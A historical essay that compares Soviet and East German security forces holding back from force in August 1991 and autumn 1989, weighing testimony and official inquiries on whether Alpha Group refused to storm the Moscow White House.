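# When Security Forces Refused: Moscow 1991, East Germany 1989 and the Study of Defection

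## The security forces of two states and the four ways of holding back

In the study of politics, defection means that soldiers, police or secret police hold back from using force for the rulers they serve. Most discussions of it include two cases from the last years of communist rule in Europe. In August 1991, eight senior Soviet officials tried to take power in Moscow, and Alpha Group, the elite counter-terrorist assault unit of the KGB (the Soviet secret police), did not storm the building where their opponents had gathered. In October and November 1989, East German police, secret police and border guards did not use force to stop crowds from marching through Leipzig and then passing through the Berlin Wall.

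Historians and political scientists study these cases to learn when a state's security forces stop serving it. The cases also support a newer argument about automated enforcement, meaning surveillance, policing or armed force carried out by machines, with no person able to decline at the point of action. According to this argument, a ruler who needs people to do the shooting can go only as far as those people are willing to go, and automated enforcement would remove that limit. The argument depends on what the security forces did, and they acted rather differently in the two countries.

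### Who controlled armed force

Both states divided their armed forces among several ministries. In East Germany, the ruling Socialist Unity Party (SED) also had its own militia.

| State | Force | Superior at the time | Main task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, August 1991 | Army | Defence Minister Dmitry Yazov | War; tank and rifle divisions near Moscow |
| | Airborne troops | Pavel Grachev, under Yazov | Fast deployment, including inside the country |
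| | Internal Troops and riot police | Interior Minister Boris Pugo | Guard duty and crowd control |
| | KGB, including Alpha Group | KGB chairman Vladimir Kryuchkov | Secret police, espionage, special operations |
| East Germany, autumn 1989 | National People's Army | Defence Minister Heinz Kessler | War |
| | Border troops | Defence Ministry | Guarding the Wall and the frontier |
| | People's Police | Interior Minister Friedrich Dickel | Policing, including riot units |
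| | Stasi (Ministry for State Security) | Erich Mielke | Secret police and foreign intelligence |
| | Combat groups | The SED | Workplace militia of part-time armed employees |

*Military Defection During the Collapse of the Soviet Union*, a comparative study of all fifteen Soviet republics, counts more than five million people in the Soviet military, about 350,000 internal troops in the Interior Ministry and about 250,000 people in the KGB. The two smaller services served partly to guard against the military, which scholars call counterbalancing. The KGB's Third Chief Directorate ran political surveillance inside the armed forces. According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), it stationed officers at every level down to the company, and they reported to KGB headquarters through a separate chain of command. An officer with doubts about an order therefore had good reason to keep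 them to himself. Some scholars doubt that the KGB and the Interior Ministry could have held the army in check, though the comparative study describes this as a minority view.

Orders to the army ran from the party leader, who from 1990 was also president, through the Defence Minister and the General Staff to the military districts and divisions. By 1991 officers had learned that they could be blamed for obeying orders. On 9 April 1989 Interior Ministry troops and army units dispersed a rally in Tbilisi, the capital of Soviet Georgia, and 19 people died. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, and his colleagues would not acknowledge their part in ordering the operation, and the public blamed the army. The political scientist Brian Taylor, on whose work the comparative study draws, called the military's lasting hesitation to act inside the country a "Tbilisi syndrome".

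In August 1991 Yazov, Kryuchkov and Pugo all joined the State Committee on the State of Emergency (the Emergency Committee, or GKChP), the eight-member body that tried to take power, so the committee could send its orders through the ordinary ministries. Yazov sent troops into Moscow simply by briefing the high command and then issuing the order. In *The Russian Military's Role in Politics*, Brusstar and Jones (1995) found no evidence that any of the generals at the briefing refused.

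An attack on the White House, the seat of the Russian republic's parliament and government, was harder because paratroopers, internal troops, riot police and KGB special units had to move together. Yazov's deputy Vladislav Achalov and the KGB's deputy chairman Gennady Ageyev planned it for their chiefs. Grachev and the deputy interior minister, Boris Gromov, took on their services' parts in it. Viktor Karpukhin, who commanded Alpha Group, was the link between the KGB leadership and his own officers. The order could stop with any of these men, and a delay in one service would hold up the rest.

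The committee's right to command was also in doubt. Vice President Gennady Yanayev had signed a decree that gave him Gorbachev's powers, on the pretext that Gorbachev was ill. Boris Yeltsin, the elected president of the Russian republic, called the takeover unconstitutional and claimed command of all Soviet forces on Russian territory. An officer in Moscow could therefore disobey the committee by obeying Yeltsin.

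East Germany had no such contest at the top. Erich Honecker led the SED and chaired the National Defence Council. The party was present in every service, and many officers and soldiers were members. Foothill College's *German Unification Case Study* describes the line between internal and external security as indistinct. The Library of Congress country study groups the border troops with the regular armed forces and classes the Interior Ministry's agencies, the Stasi's agencies and the combat groups as paramilitary. In each district, a standing committee under the SED's first secretary brought together the local chiefs of police, Stasi and army. The committee could put thousands of men on the streets, but it relied on Berlin for the political decision to use force. The several hundred thousand Soviet troops based in the country, its largest military force, took their orders from Moscow.

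Two ministries staffed the Berlin crossing points. The border troops had answered to the Defence Ministry since 1961, and the reference page *Ministry of National Defense* lists their chief among the deputy ministers in 1987. The officers who checked papers and let people through belonged to passport control units, whose members wore border-guard uniform but were Stasi men under Stasi orders.

### The two crises in outline

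The Moscow crisis lasted about three days.

- 18 August 1991: Five officials flew to Gorbachev's holiday home at Foros in Crimea and asked him to endorse a state of emergency. He refused, as Michigan State University's *The August Coup* recounts, and the plotters cut him off there. In Moscow Yazov briefed the generals.
- 19 August: The Emergency Committee announced the state of emergency on radio and television. Tanks of the Taman and Kantemir divisions entered Moscow. Yeltsin reached the White House and denounced the committee, and Muscovites began to build barricades around the building.
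- 20 August: Gorbachev and the leaders of several republics had planned to sign a new union treaty that day, which would have moved much of the central government's power to the republics. The plotters had acted to prevent it. Generals and KGB officials planned an attack on the White House while the crowd outside it grew.
- Night of 20 to 21 August: Three young men died in a clash with armoured vehicles. No assault on the White House took place.
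- 21 August: The Defence Ministry's leadership decided to withdraw the troops, and the coup collapsed. Gorbachev returned to Moscow.

The East German crisis ran for most of the autumn of 1989.

- September: Tens of thousands of East Germans left for the West through Hungary. In Leipzig people began to march after the Monday prayers for peace at the Church of St Nicholas.
- 7 October: On the state's fortieth anniversary police broke up protests in East Berlin and other cities with beatings and mass arrests.
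- 9 October: About 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, and the 8,000 members of the security forces on duty eventually withdrew. The figures come from *9 October in Leipzig*, a page of an exhibition on the revolution of 1989.
- 18 October: The SED replaced Honecker with Egon Krenz.
- 9 November: An SED spokesman announced new rules for travel to the West. Crowds went to the Berlin crossings the same evening, and officers there opened the gates during the night.

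### Open refusal, stalling, inaction and changing sides

The comparative study of the Soviet republics uses a general definition of defection from the political scientist Risa Brooks. Military actors defect when they abandon a basic commitment to defend their principal (the ruler or government they work for), fail to carry out orders, or do not report for duty. This covers both a general who joins the opposition and a conscript who stays at home. Four narrower terms distinguish the kinds of conduct that matter in Moscow and East Germany. The examples here are invented.

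Open refusal means telling a superior that one will not carry out an order. For example, a colonel tells a captain to clear a square, and the captain answers, "My company won't do that."

Stalling means accepting an order and then delaying it, questioning it or carrying out only part of it until it lapses. For example, a major might agree to attack at midnight, then ask for the order in writing, report a fuel shortage, and still not have moved by dawn.

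Inaction without orders means holding back when superiors have given no clear instruction to use force. For example, a police lieutenant who calls headquarters and gets no answer might keep his men in their trucks while the crowd goes by.

A unit changes sides when it puts itself at the service of the rulers' opponents, as when a tank officer drives his company to the opposition's headquarters and asks where to position the tanks.

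These carry very different risks. The captain exposes himself as soon as he speaks, while the lieutenant may not have disobeyed anyone. The major can deny that he is stalling, which is also why historians find it so hard to tell stalling from incompetence.

In practice, officers did not always keep to one form. Viktor Samsonov, who commanded the Leningrad military district, announced the state of emergency on television, but by the early hours of 21 August, with the coup failing, he had declared himself neutral. According to Brusstar and Jones, Grachev sat through the planning of the assault, thought it a "dubious idea" and kept his opinion to himself. Meanwhile he negotiated privately with Yeltsin's side and promised to defy an order to attack. His promise was less than open refusal because no superior heard it, and it did not yet put a unit at Yeltsin's service.

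Who counts as a defector also depends on who counts as the ruler. *Military Defection During the Collapse of the Soviet Union* measures loyalty to Gorbachev's government, so it counts the chiefs who launched the coup as defectors. The familiar account measures loyalty to the Emergency Committee instead, so its defectors are the men who failed to help those chiefs. Either usage is defensible, but the committee is the better standard for judging whether armed men restrain the people who command them, because its members ran the ministries that issued the orders.

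Popular accounts tend to describe all of this as "refused orders". Desk Russie's *Thirty Years Since the August Coup* (2021) says that the members of Alpha Group told their own commander they would not join the storming of the White House, and calls this the first refusal of a direct order by any Soviet military unit. In recollections published by the Carnegie Endowment (2011), they refused an order to open fire on the people. The Christian Science Monitor's *The Soviet August Coup still resonates 20 years later* says they refused the Emergency Committee's orders on 21 August, and the coup then collapsed. The accounts differ on which order Alpha Group refused and whom it refused. This was also probably not the first such refusal. According to the comparative study, an ethnic Georgian unit in Tbilisi did not fire on Georgian protesters in 1956, although its superiors ordered it to.

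Brusstar and Jones give a much less heroic account of the army. Nobody at the planning meeting on 20 August refused his task, few troops went over to Yeltsin, and Yazov, on hearing how large the crowd was, never gave the order to advance. If they are right, "the army refused" is the wrong description of Moscow, though this does not settle what Alpha Group did, since Alpha answered to the KGB. *9 October in Leipzig* attributes the withdrawal there to the size of the march and the absence of orders from Berlin to intervene, which means the security forces had no such order to refuse.

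These differences matter for the claim that soldiers are a last check on rulers. When a soldier refuses a clear order, the soldier is the check. When rulers never give the order, their own hesitation prevents the use of force, and a machine in the soldier's place might also have done nothing. But rulers may hesitate because they expect soldiers to refuse. In that case the soldiers restrain them without doing anything, which is hard for historians to prove.

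### The evidence and its typical biases

Archives are the best guide to what superiors ordered, since the people who wrote the papers did not yet know how things would end, but they contain much less about the lower ranks. The National Security Archive (2011), a research institute at George Washington University, released documents on the coup that include an account by a Gorbachev insider, the British ambassador's analysis, a debate in the Russian parliament and records of President George H. W. Bush's telephone calls. Such collections rarely record what an officer said to his men at night. Officials also destroy files, as the Stasi did from November 1989.

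Inquiries and trials can compel witnesses to testify and test their accounts against each other. Their weakness is that they exist to assign blame, usually on behalf of the side that won. Notes on the coup published by RESDAL, a Latin American defence research network, mention a commission appointed by the Soviet parliament that accused the command of the Transcaucasus military district of working with the Georgian Interior Ministry. Defendants also have reason to deny giving an order or to insist that a superior gave it.

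Comparative case studies draw on all of this. Scholars usually pick cases because something dramatic happened, so the quiet days when police obeyed get less attention.

Datasets cover many more cases but reduce each to a yes or a no. NAVCO 2.0, Erica Chenoweth and Orion Lewis's widely used dataset on protest campaigns, records whether a regime lost the support of its forces through major defections or shifts of loyalty. For the Soviet collapse, it covers seven of the fifteen republics and records defection in only two, Georgia and Russia. The comparative study found defection by subordinates in thirteen republics. Some of that gap comes from missing data and some from definition, because the study also counts conscripts who evaded the draft or fled brutal hazing, and generals who joined political movements. Even in a complete dataset, defection could appear to cause a regime's fall when the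 forces had defected because the regime was already losing.

What soldiers say in surveys may differ from what they do under pressure from a commander, and soldiers who fear that superiors will read their answers have reason to give loyal ones. Formal models use no testimony, and many treat defection as a coordination game, in which each actor's best choice depends on what it expects the others to do. These models can show that a mechanism is possible, but modellers choose the assumptions, often with famous cases like these in mind.

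Testimony is the only source for much of what passed between commanders and their men, and it is also the most biased. Once a coup has failed, every officer who took part has a reason to say he refused. After August 1991 the Defence Ministry portrayed Yazov as acting with a few isolated conspirators, although Brusstar and Jones show that several other senior commanders took part. Air Force chief Yevgeny Shaposhnikov later claimed he had been planning an air assault on the Kremlin in case Yazov ordered an attack on the White House. The Gorbachev Foundation (2011), which has an interest in protecting its founder's reputation, complained that versions of the coup were multiplying every year, especially around anniversaries.

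Grachev testified that he attended planning sessions with KGB officials on 5 and 16 August, before the coup began. The Moscow Times' *The Military's Role in Defeating the Coup* reports his account of the evening of 19 August, when he says Achalov ordered him to arrest Yeltsin. He says that he and all his deputies refused, knowing that they would face a military tribunal if the coup succeeded. The two accounts concern different orders, so both may be true. But the second rests on Grachev's word, and it did him no harm with Yeltsin, who made him defence minister in 1992. The article attributes his conduct mainly to a wish to end up on the winning side.

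Admissions that go against the speaker's interest deserve more weight. Gromov confirmed that no one at the planning meeting on 20 August refused the task he was given, though a story of refusal would have served him better at the time. But he still had some interest in saying that everyone agreed, because it spread the blame.

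## Moscow, August 1991: testimony and inquiries on the order to storm the parliament

Alpha Group's officers became famous for refusing to storm the White House, but the Russian officials who investigated the KGB that autumn concluded that nobody had ordered them to. The people making each claim were well placed to know, and most of them had something to gain from their version. This section follows about fifty hours in Moscow, from Yazov's first directive to the withdrawal of his troops, and then compares what each man said afterwards and to whom.

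### Fifty hours

Yazov issued his first directive at about 4:30 a.m. on Monday 19 August. *Leading Plotters in the Armed Forces* (Foye, 1991), a research paper for Radio Liberty, summarises the coded text, which a Moscow newspaper later printed. Yazov cancelled leave, put units on alert and told commanders to cooperate with the KGB, the Interior Ministry and "healthy forces" in local government. At 6 a.m. he briefed the Defence Ministry's leaders again. Yevgeny Shaposhnikov, then head of the air force, recalled that Yazov named Yanayev as acting president, raised the forces' readiness and said he wanted no blood spilled.

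The KGB's job that morning was to deal with Yeltsin. Sergei Stepashin, a Russian legislator who led one of the official inquiries, described the plans at a parliamentary hearing on 4 February 1992, which the journal Demokratizatsiya published in translation in 1995 as *Supreme Soviet Investigation of the 1991 Coup*. Stepashin thought KGB officers could easily have seized Yeltsin at his country house, at the White House, or by landing his plane at the Chkalovsky airfield, but they did none of these. Other officers had instructions to detain about 40 people on the first day but detained only a few. At 10 a.m. Viktor Ivanenko, who ran the Russian republic's own KGB with a staff of 25, told every KGB branch in Russia to take orders only from Yeltsin.

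By then the army was in the city, though witnesses still dispute its numbers. Shaposhnikov said the Moscow garrison was reinforced with about 5,000 men, more than 350 tanks and 380 airborne combat vehicles. Pavel Felgenhauer, a military journalist who spent the coup in and around the White House, puts the army at under 10,000 men in his Moscow Times account, *Moscow in 1991, Grozny in 1995*. He estimates that all the forces together, including paratroopers, Interior Ministry and KGB troops, had up to 20,000 men and more than 100 tanks. He points out that the Chinese leadership sent over 100,000 men into Beijing, a smaller city, in 1989. Nobody in Moscow had effective command of all the units, and the city police stayed neutral.

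A column of tanks from the Taman division reached the embankment below the White House and stopped in front of a crowd of Yeltsin's supporters. Felgenhauer says the tanks had no ammunition and the soldiers' own guns were not loaded. General Konstantin Kobets, who organised the defence of the White House, later told parliament that the tanks and armoured carriers did have ammunition, because deploying without it would have breached the alert orders. They may have been describing different units. Yeltsin's men then persuaded Major Sergei Yevdokimov, whose tanks were guarding a nearby bridge, to move six of them up to the building. Officers on Kobets's staff immediately telephoned friends in the army to say that part of the Taman division had gone over to Yeltsin, which caused some panic at the Defence Ministry.

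Felgenhauer counted just over 100 guns in the parliament building, mostly short assault rifles and pistols, with a few machine guns, and the professional officers inside expected to lose. Their mood changed when thousands of demonstrators arrived, because an army that was reluctant to kill civilians in its own capital would have to go through them.

At 10 p.m., Alexander Lebed, Grachev's deputy in the airborne troops, arrived at the White House with a battalion of paratroopers and up to 20 light armoured vehicles. He announced that he had orders to "secure" the building, which could mean protecting it or taking it. Colonel Alexander Tsalko, Kobets's deputy, saw Lebed with Alpha officers who had come to reconnoitre, and concluded that an attack was coming. He told the demonstrators to stop the paratroopers ten metres from the walls with friendly embraces. Young people with flags climbed on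 to the vehicles and sat on the hatches so that the men inside could not get out quickly. The battalion left on the morning of 20 August without explanation.

At the midday meeting later that day, by Gromov's admission, no one refused his task. According to Felgenhauer, who drew on documents that surfaced afterwards, the plan was for paratroopers to open corridors through the crowd and storm the entrances, and for Alpha then to clear the building room by room. Meanwhile, the state of emergency was failing in the streets. General Mikhail Kolesnikov, chief of staff of the ground forces, went to help impose martial law and a curfew on the capital. He told Felgenhauer that he asked the local staff what troops they had, said it was hopeless, and went home for a nap, advising them to do the same. Felgenhauer also met a major with ten tanks who had not slept for almost 40 hours and whose men had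 no rations.

Shortly after midnight on 21 August, Dmitry Komar, Ilya Krichevsky and Vladimir Usov died when a column of infantry fighting vehicles tried to force its way out of a barricaded underpass on the Garden Ring, the ring road near the White House. The column was on patrol and had no part in any assault. Six months later, at a second parliamentary hearing, the deputy Gleb Yakunin complained that Moscow's prosecutors had not held the crew guilty and asked who was. Shaposhnikov said he was very sorry and that it was up to the prosecutors to decide guilt. Demokratizatsiya printed the hearing as *Russian Supreme Soviet Investigation of the 1991 Coup*.

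The assault did not take place. During the night Achalov told Yazov how large the crowd was, and Yazov halted the troops. In the morning Yazov telephoned Kryuchkov to say that he was "withdrawing from these games", and the Defence Ministry's leadership met at 8 a.m. and decided to pull the troops out of the city.

### Yeltsin, Karpukhin and Grachev tell their stories

Yeltsin gave the heroic version in an interview with Russian television on 25 August, four days after the coup collapsed. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Yeltsin Says Yes to 20 Men*, he said that the KGB's leaders had called in about 20 Alpha commanders and bullied them one by one with threats of court martial and execution, but none agreed. The leaders then gathered all of them in a gym, and they refused again. Yeltsin said Alpha was to disperse the crowd and break in at 6 p.m. on 20 August, but the commanders' refusal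 delayed the start to 8 p.m., 10 p.m., 1 a.m. and finally 3 a.m. By his account, the attackers were to shoot their way through the first floor, reach his offices and capture him, or shoot him if he seemed likely to escape. He said they also had a list of 11 others to capture or, preferably, shoot.

He attributed all this to defectors and documents, so his account was secondhand. He also had a political reason to be generous to Alpha, the most capable assault unit in Moscow, which his enemies had controlled a week earlier. He was publicly thanking its officers for saving "Russia, the Soviet Union and the world".

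The Irish Times obituary *KGB general who refused to obey orders and arrest Yeltsin* reports what Karpukhin, Alpha's commander, told a Russian interviewer. He said Kryuchkov summoned him on 19 August, told him that the country's fate depended on him, and gave him command of 15,000 specially trained KGB and Interior Ministry troops to storm the White House and take Yeltsin to a "special location" outside Moscow. "Everything depended on me," Karpukhin said, and "I refused." He said that from the very beginning he had done everything to avoid carrying out the order.

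Parts of Karpukhin's account are hard to believe. By Felgenhauer's figures, the paratroopers, Interior Ministry and KGB together had little more than 10,000 men in the city, so Karpukhin's figure of 15,000 is either inflated or includes units that never arrived. Other Alpha officers say that Karpukhin first meant to obey. The Irish Times adds a later report that Alpha polled all its officers, who agreed that an attack would be illegal. If so, the officers refused and their commander followed them. At the first parliamentary hearing, the deputy R. M. Akhunov recalled a similar story from interviews in the newspaper Literaturnaya Gazeta, in which Alpha's commander assembled his senior officers and each independently declined.

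These versions all describe a meeting and a series of individual refusals, but they differ on who was asking. In Yeltsin's account, the KGB's leaders pressed the officers directly, so Kryuchkov or his deputies would have heard the refusals themselves. In the Literaturnaya Gazeta version, Karpukhin put the question, and his superiors need not have known the answer until he chose to tell them. The difference matters because the refusals could have influenced the plotters only if they knew about them.

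Grachev also says that on the evening of 19 August, after he and his deputies had refused Achalov's order to arrest Yeltsin, he telephoned Karpukhin, who agreed not to carry out the arrest either. Alexander Golts, who repeats the claim in The Moscow Times, calls Grachev's conduct an attempt to look like a supporter of both sides. Grachev told the plotters that Lebed's battalion had "established control" of the parliament, and told Yeltsin that he had sent it to protect him.

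Yazov gave a third account of that battalion in a 1994 interview. He said that Yeltsin had asked Grachev for troops to protect the White House, and that Grachev, who lacked the authority to send them, rang him and got permission. Yazov thought both Grachev and Lebed had behaved properly, by which he did not mean that they had resisted. His account fits Grachev's sworn testimony about the planning sessions. An open refusal on the evening of 19 August is harder to reconcile with the midday meeting on 20 August, because Achalov would have been bringing a man who had just disobeyed him into the planning of the assault. He might have done so if he had few alternatives, but Grachev is the only source for the refusal, whereas several witnesses described the planning.

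### Five inquiries and a criminal case

Russian and Soviet authorities set up five official inquiries within weeks.

| Inquiry | Led by | What became of its findings |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet parliament's commission | Deputy Obolensky | Worked in secret |
| State commission on the KGB | Sergei Stepashin | Reported to Gorbachev and the republics; Stepashin summarised its findings in February 1992 |
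| Defence Ministry commission | Konstantin Kobets | Worked from 5 September to 5 November 1991; Shaposhnikov and Kobets summarised its findings in February 1992 |
| KGB's internal inquiry | Anatoly Oleinikov | Komsomolskaya Pravda printed leaked conclusions |
| Russian parliament's commission | Lev Ponomarev | Held the only public hearings; parliament never published the transcripts |

J. Michael Waller, who edited the translated transcripts, writes that the speaker of the Russian parliament closed Ponomarev's commission when it began tracing the money and property that party and KGB officials had moved out of reach. Its hearings are therefore the closest thing to a public record of the other inquiries' findings.

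None of the men in charge was neutral. Kobets had commanded the defence of the White House and then investigated the officers on the other side. Stepashin had also been among the defenders, and when he testified he was a deputy minister in the Security Ministry, which had taken over much of the KGB. He had an interest in blaming the KGB's old leaders and sparing its staff, who now worked for him. In the second instalment of *Supreme Soviet Investigation of the 1991 Coup*, Vadim Bakatin, who ran the KGB for three months after the coup, also told the commission that responsibility should stop with the leadership, since every small cell contained people who had been for the coup, against it, active and passive.

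The investigators also lacked documents. Stepashin had free access to the KGB's files, but he said that its leaders had ordered staff to destroy documents when they feared a crowd would storm the headquarters after the coup. He said most of the destroyed papers concerned the KGB's part in the coup. His commission filled the gaps by questioning former KGB employees.

His account of the KGB's staff was much less dramatic than Yeltsin's. He said that most of them, and not only the lower ranks, "simply sabotaged some orders and instructions". He compared it to an Italian strike, in which workers follow the rules so slowly that nothing gets done. He had interviewed officers who had orders to detain people on the list of about 40. They knew the addresses and the routes but did not carry out the orders. By his preliminary count, about 70 per cent of the KGB's regional branches in Russia did not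 support the Emergency Committee, and he said they had complied with Ivanenko's message. He praised their courage, because on 19 August nobody knew who would win. His reading is generous, since a regional office could comply with the message by doing nothing.

The prosecutors ran a separate criminal investigation. The Los Angeles Times' *Anger Over Soviet Coup Subsiding* (1992) reported that they had questioned more than 2,000 witnesses, filled 125 volumes and charged twelve former officials with conspiring to seize power. In 1992, before any court had heard the case, Russia's prosecutor general, Valentin Stepankov, and his deputy Yevgeny Lisov, who led the investigation, published a book about it, *Kremlyovskiy zagovor* ("The Kremlin Conspiracy"). They found no refusals among the high command and wrote that the army had carried out Yazov's order to bring troops into Moscow "with military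 accuracy". They portrayed Yazov as a marshal whom politicians had used as a toy.

A trial might have tested these accounts under cross-examination, but parliament amnestied the accused in February 1994. According to The Independent, only Valentin Varennikov, commander of the ground forces, refused the amnesty, because he wanted a public verdict. The court acquitted him. He had spent most of the coup in Crimea and Kiev, so his trial was poorly suited to establishing what happened at the White House.

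### What Alpha was ordered to do

Stepashin said his commission had taken depositions from Karpukhin and members of Alpha, which indicated that no one had given the order to storm. The KGB's leaders had told Karpukhin and officers from the army and the Interior Ministry to reconnoitre the White House and find approach routes. They did that, and no further command came. Stepashin added that neither the KGB's leaders nor the Emergency Committee gave the final order to arrest Yeltsin. He was annoyed by newspaper stories that Alpha had arrived late or slipped up, because Alpha was "never late anywhere".

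Akhunov then put the Literaturnaya Gazeta interviews to Stepashin and asked whom the deputies were supposed to believe. "It's your business whom you believe," Stepashin answered. "I said what I know."

This evidence deserves some weight, partly because a story of refusal would have suited both Stepashin and Karpukhin. Stepashin had stood with the defenders and was now helping to run the service from which the supposed heroes came. Karpukhin was a KGB general facing investigators in the autumn of 1991, and he could hardly have offered a better excuse than disobedience. However, Stepashin gave parliament only a summary of the depositions, and he may have oversimplified them.

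Shaposhnikov testified that neither Yazov's briefing nor his written directive contained any instruction to use weapons against civilians. That is probably true, but it is weaker evidence than it looks on whether there was an order to storm the parliament. The directive concerned alert levels, guards and patrols, and it dates from the first morning, when the plotters did not expect to need an assault. In any case, Alpha took its orders from Kryuchkov, not Yazov.

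The lack of a written order to storm also proves little. Golts says the plotters refused to put their orders in writing for fear of leaving a trail. Shaposhnikov told the hearing that moving a regiment on a spoken instruction had been common practice. According to a newspaper report cited by Foye, a staff officer of the Moscow military district said before the coup that Achalov had given "oral" orders about seizing key points in cities. If Kryuchkov did order an assault, he most likely did so orally, and KGB staff may have burned any written order that week.

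Other evidence shows the plan was serious. Lisov, who said he agreed completely with Stepashin's conclusions, told the same hearing that the KGB had prepared to storm the parliament and then "liquidate" the Russian leaders who resisted most. His investigators had also found an unsigned KGB paper, dated 19 August, in Yanayev's office. It advised the new rulers never to negotiate with the public, and to crush opposition at the outset if they wanted to limit bloodshed.

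Distinguishing two kinds of order resolves most of the contradiction. Armed forces normally assign a task in one order, so that units can reconnoitre and prepare, and start the operation with another. Gromov's testimony that nobody "refused to perform the task assigned to him" shows that the planners had assigned tasks. Stepashin likewise described an order to reconnoitre, which Karpukhin received, and an order to storm, which nobody gave. Alpha's officers could therefore have learned that they were to attack at a stated hour, told Karpukhin that they would not, and waited through the night without anyone giving the command. Both the officers' claim that they refused to storm the White House and the investigators' conclusion that no one ordered it could then be true. Yeltsin's list of start times also fits, since planners set such times in advance and can let them pass.

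This is the most likely reconstruction, though no document confirms it. If it is right, the officers did refuse an assigned task when the coup might still have succeeded. Contrary to popular accounts, they did not defy a command to attack, and nobody can say for certain how many would have held to their position if that command had come.

### Who stopped the attack

Yeltsin said the Alpha commanders stopped the assault, and Vladimir Rebrikov, a member of the Russian parliament's commission, broadly agreed. Rebrikov told the hearing that the coup failed because of the inaction and "civil feeling" of the units meant to carry it out, and that the politicians deserved none of the credit.

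The evidence from the army's side points to Yazov. Achalov was one of the keenest supporters of the coup in the Defence Ministry, but Gromov and Grachev testified that he argued hardest that the operation was not feasible. Yazov listened to Achalov and to Shaposhnikov, who had told him privately on 20 August that the army was doing something wrong. Shaposhnikov thought Yazov had never made up his mind to use force. He told the deputies that if Yazov had been fully committed, "I would never have made it out of there."

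Without Yazov's paratroopers to open corridors through the crowd, Alpha would have had to force its own way in. The army's hesitation was therefore enough to stop the plan, whatever Alpha had decided. Alpha's refusal might also have been enough, but only if Kryuchkov knew of it in time, and the only evidence that he did is Yeltsin's interview. No witness at the hearings described Kryuchkov cancelling the attack, and he seems to have waited for conditions that were never met.

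There are two accounts of the final morning. According to Foye, Deputy Defence Minister Yuri Yashin told reporters that the assembled leadership ordered the withdrawal at about 9 a.m., before it was clear that the coup would fail, and urged a "tense and very agitated" Yazov to leave the committee. In Shaposhnikov's version, Yazov agreed in principle but said he first had to report to the committee, whose members then came to his office. Shaposhnikov said that by the time they arrived, they already believed the undertaking was over and were looking for a way to save face. Yashin clearly wanted to show the ministry as the first state body to turn against the coup, so Shaposhnikov's less flattering account is easier to trust.

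### Which actors defected

The four forms of defection fit some of these men better than others. The ratings here take the Emergency Committee as the ruler.

| Actor | Conduct | Form | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha's officers | Told their commander they would not attack | Open refusal, of an assigned task | Several accounts; details conflict |
| Karpukhin | Reconnoitred the building, later claimed delay and refusal | Stalling | His own word; other officers say he first meant to obey |
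| Grachev | Helped plan the attack while making promises to Yeltsin | Stalling; open refusal to arrest Yeltsin only on his own word | Strong for the planning, weak for the refusal |
| Lebed | Took a battalion to the White House and left the next morning | None clearly | His orders were ambiguous, and Yazov may have approved them |
| KGB officers with detention orders | Let most of the detentions lapse | Stalling | Stepashin's interviews with them |
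| Kolesnikov | Declined to organise martial law and went home | Stalling | His own word |
| Moscow police | Stayed neutral | Inaction without orders, probably | Felgenhauer's observation |
| Yevdokimov | Moved six tanks to the White House | Changing sides | Prosecutors and eyewitness |
| Shaposhnikov | Argued against the coup to Yazov's face | None; he had no order to attack | His own word |

Yazov and Kryuchkov are missing from the table because they belonged to the committee. When Yazov held the troops back on the night of 20 August, he was a ruler losing his nerve, and counting that as a soldier's disobedience would be misleading. Grachev's case shows how much the coding depends on timing. He had helped to plan the attack, and a few days later he was celebrated as one of its opponents, although nobody had ever required him to choose a side.

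Stalling was by far the most common form of defection. One officer in the table changed sides with his unit, and Alpha is the only group with a reasonable claim to have openly refused. This fits how Kobets and Shaposhnikov later decided whom to punish. Shaposhnikov said that practically everyone had complied with Yazov's directive and that this was no reason to accuse anybody. He and Kobets removed about thirty senior commanders, mainly those who had gone further by organising meetings in support of the committee or punishing subordinates who opposed it.

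### Why they held back

There is some evidence that legality was a motive, though it is also the motive that sounds best afterwards. Alpha's officers reportedly agreed that the attack would be unlawful, and Yeltsin and Ivanenko had given them a rival authority to obey. But the same committee, with the same doubtful authority, had ordered tanks into Moscow on 19 August, and the generals sent them without argument. The difference was that the later order meant killing people. If the committee's lack of authority had been the main concern, one would expect refusals on the first morning as well as the second night.

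Karpukhin said he could have taken the building in under 30 minutes. Stepashin heard the same from him, and the defenders' officers also believed they would lose. All of them said the obstacle was the crowd of tens of thousands, and Stepashin estimated that an assault would cause thousands of civilian casualties. Karpukhin spoke of a "slaughterhouse" and said he felt no malice towards the people outside, who were "absolutely ordinary". The reluctance was probably sincere, but it had limits, because Alpha had taken part in a deadly assault in Vilnius only seven months earlier.

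Fear of blame, which had lingered in the army since Tbilisi, also played a part. Golts quotes a later interview in which Lebed said that from 1988 he never received a written order to deploy against civilians, "only phone calls", and that Gorbachev then behaved as though he had no idea how the troops had got there. After that experience, an unwritten order from the Emergency Committee carried very little weight, since an officer who obeyed it would have had no written proof to show a court.

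Those involved also doubted what others would do. Stepashin thought that the KGB's staff stalled because they "understood and felt that there would be no success in this putsch". Shaposhnikov said soon afterwards that he had sat through Yazov's briefing without finding anyone he could safely confide in. Kryuchkov was bugging Yanayev, the committee's nominal head. Theorists model such situations as coordination games. In these situations, a rumour that some tanks have changed sides matters more than the tanks themselves, and Kobets's staff seem to have understood this when they made their telephone calls.

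Fear of bloodshed has the best support of these motives. It explains why the same officers accepted one order and balked at the next, and witnesses from both sides of the barricades describe it. It cannot be cleanly separated from the other motives, because a massacre would have been a moral horror, a crime for which someone would have to answer, and, as Felgenhauer argues, possibly the start of a mass rebellion that the army could not control. The crowd made all three more likely. Golts's explanation, the wish to end up on the winning side, fits the record very well for Grachev.

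### The two-signature rule

The new leaders of the armed forces and the KGB tried to make another coup harder to organise. They transferred Alpha out of the KGB and returned to the army three airborne divisions that Kryuchkov had acquired. In the Defence Ministry, Shaposhnikov ended the practice of moving troops on spoken orders. He told parliament that any troop movement for a special situation would now need the approval of the Supreme Soviet and the president. The commander-in-chief and the chief of the General Staff would both sign the order, so that everyone could see who had issued it.

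The rule directly addressed Lebed's complaint about phone calls. It also makes a conspiracy harder, since a minister acting like Yazov would need a second senior officer to sign the paper. It gives no new rights to the people who receive the order.

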